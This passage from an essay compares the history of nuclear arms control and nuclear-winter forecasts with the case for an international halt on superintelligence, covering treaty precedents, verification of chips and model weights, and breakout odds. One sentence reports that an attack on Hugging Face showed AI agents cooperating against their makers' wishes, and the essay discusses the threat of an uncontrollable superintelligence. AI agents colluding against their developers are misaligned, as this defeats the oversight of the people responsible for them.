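The first estimates of cooling soon looked too high. The 1983 model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air and left out the warmth of the oceans. In 1986 the climate scientists Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a three-dimensional model and found much milder cooling. They still expected serious harm to farming, but thought the chance of a global apocalypse from cold was very small. In 1991 Sagan warned that smoke from burning oil wells in Kuwait might damage harvests in South Asia. The smoke stayed too low to do so, and he later counted the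 warning among his mistakes.

Since 2007, several teams using modern climate models have again found that even a regional nuclear war would cause severe cooling and famine. In 2018, researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory calculated that far less soot from such a war would reach the upper atmosphere. The two sides still disagree, mostly about how cities burn and how high the smoke rises, which nobody can test at full scale.

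Critics of environmental and other scientific warnings have used nuclear winter as an example of exaggeration ever since, but there is little evidence that this greatly reduced support for arms control. Support didn't have to fall, because the case for avoiding nuclear war never depended on the theory. Hopkins had made this point to his own side before the paper was published.

The case for halting AI has fewer other arguments to support it. If researchers found that present methods would probably align a superintelligence, much of the reason for a halt would disappear. A smaller correction, from near-certain death to a 10% chance, would not defeat Scher and colleagues' argument, since they say that 10% is already unacceptable. It would do more harm to campaigners who had told the public that everyone will die.

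### How far the comparison with AI holds

Yudkowsky and Soares use the nuclear record mainly as a source of treaty clauses. In the notes to their draft treaty, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they cite the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the INF Treaty and others. They acknowledge some differences, including that the NPT limits an existing threat while their treaty would prevent one from arising. Their precedent for banning a weapon in advance is the protocol against blinding lasers, but it is a modest one because armies had many other weapons and gave up little.

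Nuclear campaigners could point to Hiroshima as proof that the bomb worked. Nobody has built a superintelligence, and although the attack on Hugging Face showed that AI agents can cooperate against their makers' wishes, it did not show that a more capable system would kill everyone. Advocates can reply that physicists foresaw the bomb years before anyone built one, and that waiting for a demonstration would have been a mistake. This is a good reply, but those physicists had measured how uranium splits, and there is no comparable measurement of which goals training will produce in a superintelligence. In that respect, the AI argument is closer to the predictions of nuclear winter than to the evidence from Hiroshima.

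The most fundamental difference is deterrence. Governments can normally control their nuclear weapons, so they could keep thousands of them and rely on the other side's fear. If nobody can control a superintelligence, a government can't keep one as a threat, and Hopkins's answer to the freeze campaign no longer applies. That should make a halt easier to agree on than disarmament was, but only among governments that believe alignment will fail. With any other government, negotiators would again face Baruch's problem of persuading a rival to stay permanently behind.

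The AI case is easier than Baruch's in one way, because no country has a superintelligence to give up. In 1946 the United States already had the bomb, and the Soviet Union was being asked to trust it during the transition. But a freeze at today's level of AI would still favor whoever is ahead, and China could object to an American lead much as the draft speech for Reagan objected to a Soviet lead in missiles.

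Inspectors under the INF Treaty could count missiles, watch people destroy them and visit the factories. AI chips are countable too, and only a few companies make the best ones, so the comparison with missiles holds fairly well for hardware. It fails for model weights, which anyone with access can copy, and for better training methods, which may fit in a short document. Both also remain useful to a party that cheats long after inspectors have left.

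The civilian uses of nuclear technology complicated arms control from the start. The officials behind the American proposals of 1946 thought inspection alone would fail, because a plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs. They therefore wanted an international authority to run such plants itself. The NPT later promised peaceful nuclear technology to countries that gave up the bomb. Reagan and Gorbachev could scrap missiles without depriving any patient of a treatment, but a halt to AI development might forbid the system that would cure cancer. MIRI's promise of narrow medical AI resembles the NPT's bargain, but nobody knows how well narrow AI would replace the systems given up.

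The last difference is between reducing a danger and preventing it entirely. Partial success was very valuable with nuclear weapons. The INF Treaty covered only a few per cent of American and Soviet warheads but was still worth signing, and it followed a series of smaller agreements going back to the partial test ban of 1963. Yudkowsky and Soares advise against starting with smaller steps on AI because they think the situation is already out of hand.

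They also note that the NPT, which people generally credit with limiting the spread of the bomb, didn't stop India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea from acquiring one. A treaty against superintelligence with that record would have failed. Suppose that 30 countries could build a forbidden weapon and that a treaty restrains each of them, independently, with a probability of 95%. On average only 1.5 countries would break out, which is a respectable result for nuclear weapons. The chance that none does is

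0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21.

If control of the chip supply leaves only three countries capable of it, the chance rises to 0.95³, or about 86%. An AI treaty therefore has to meet a much stricter standard than the NPT did, but it might have to restrain far fewer countries, as long as the chips remain hard to make and are still needed in large numbers.
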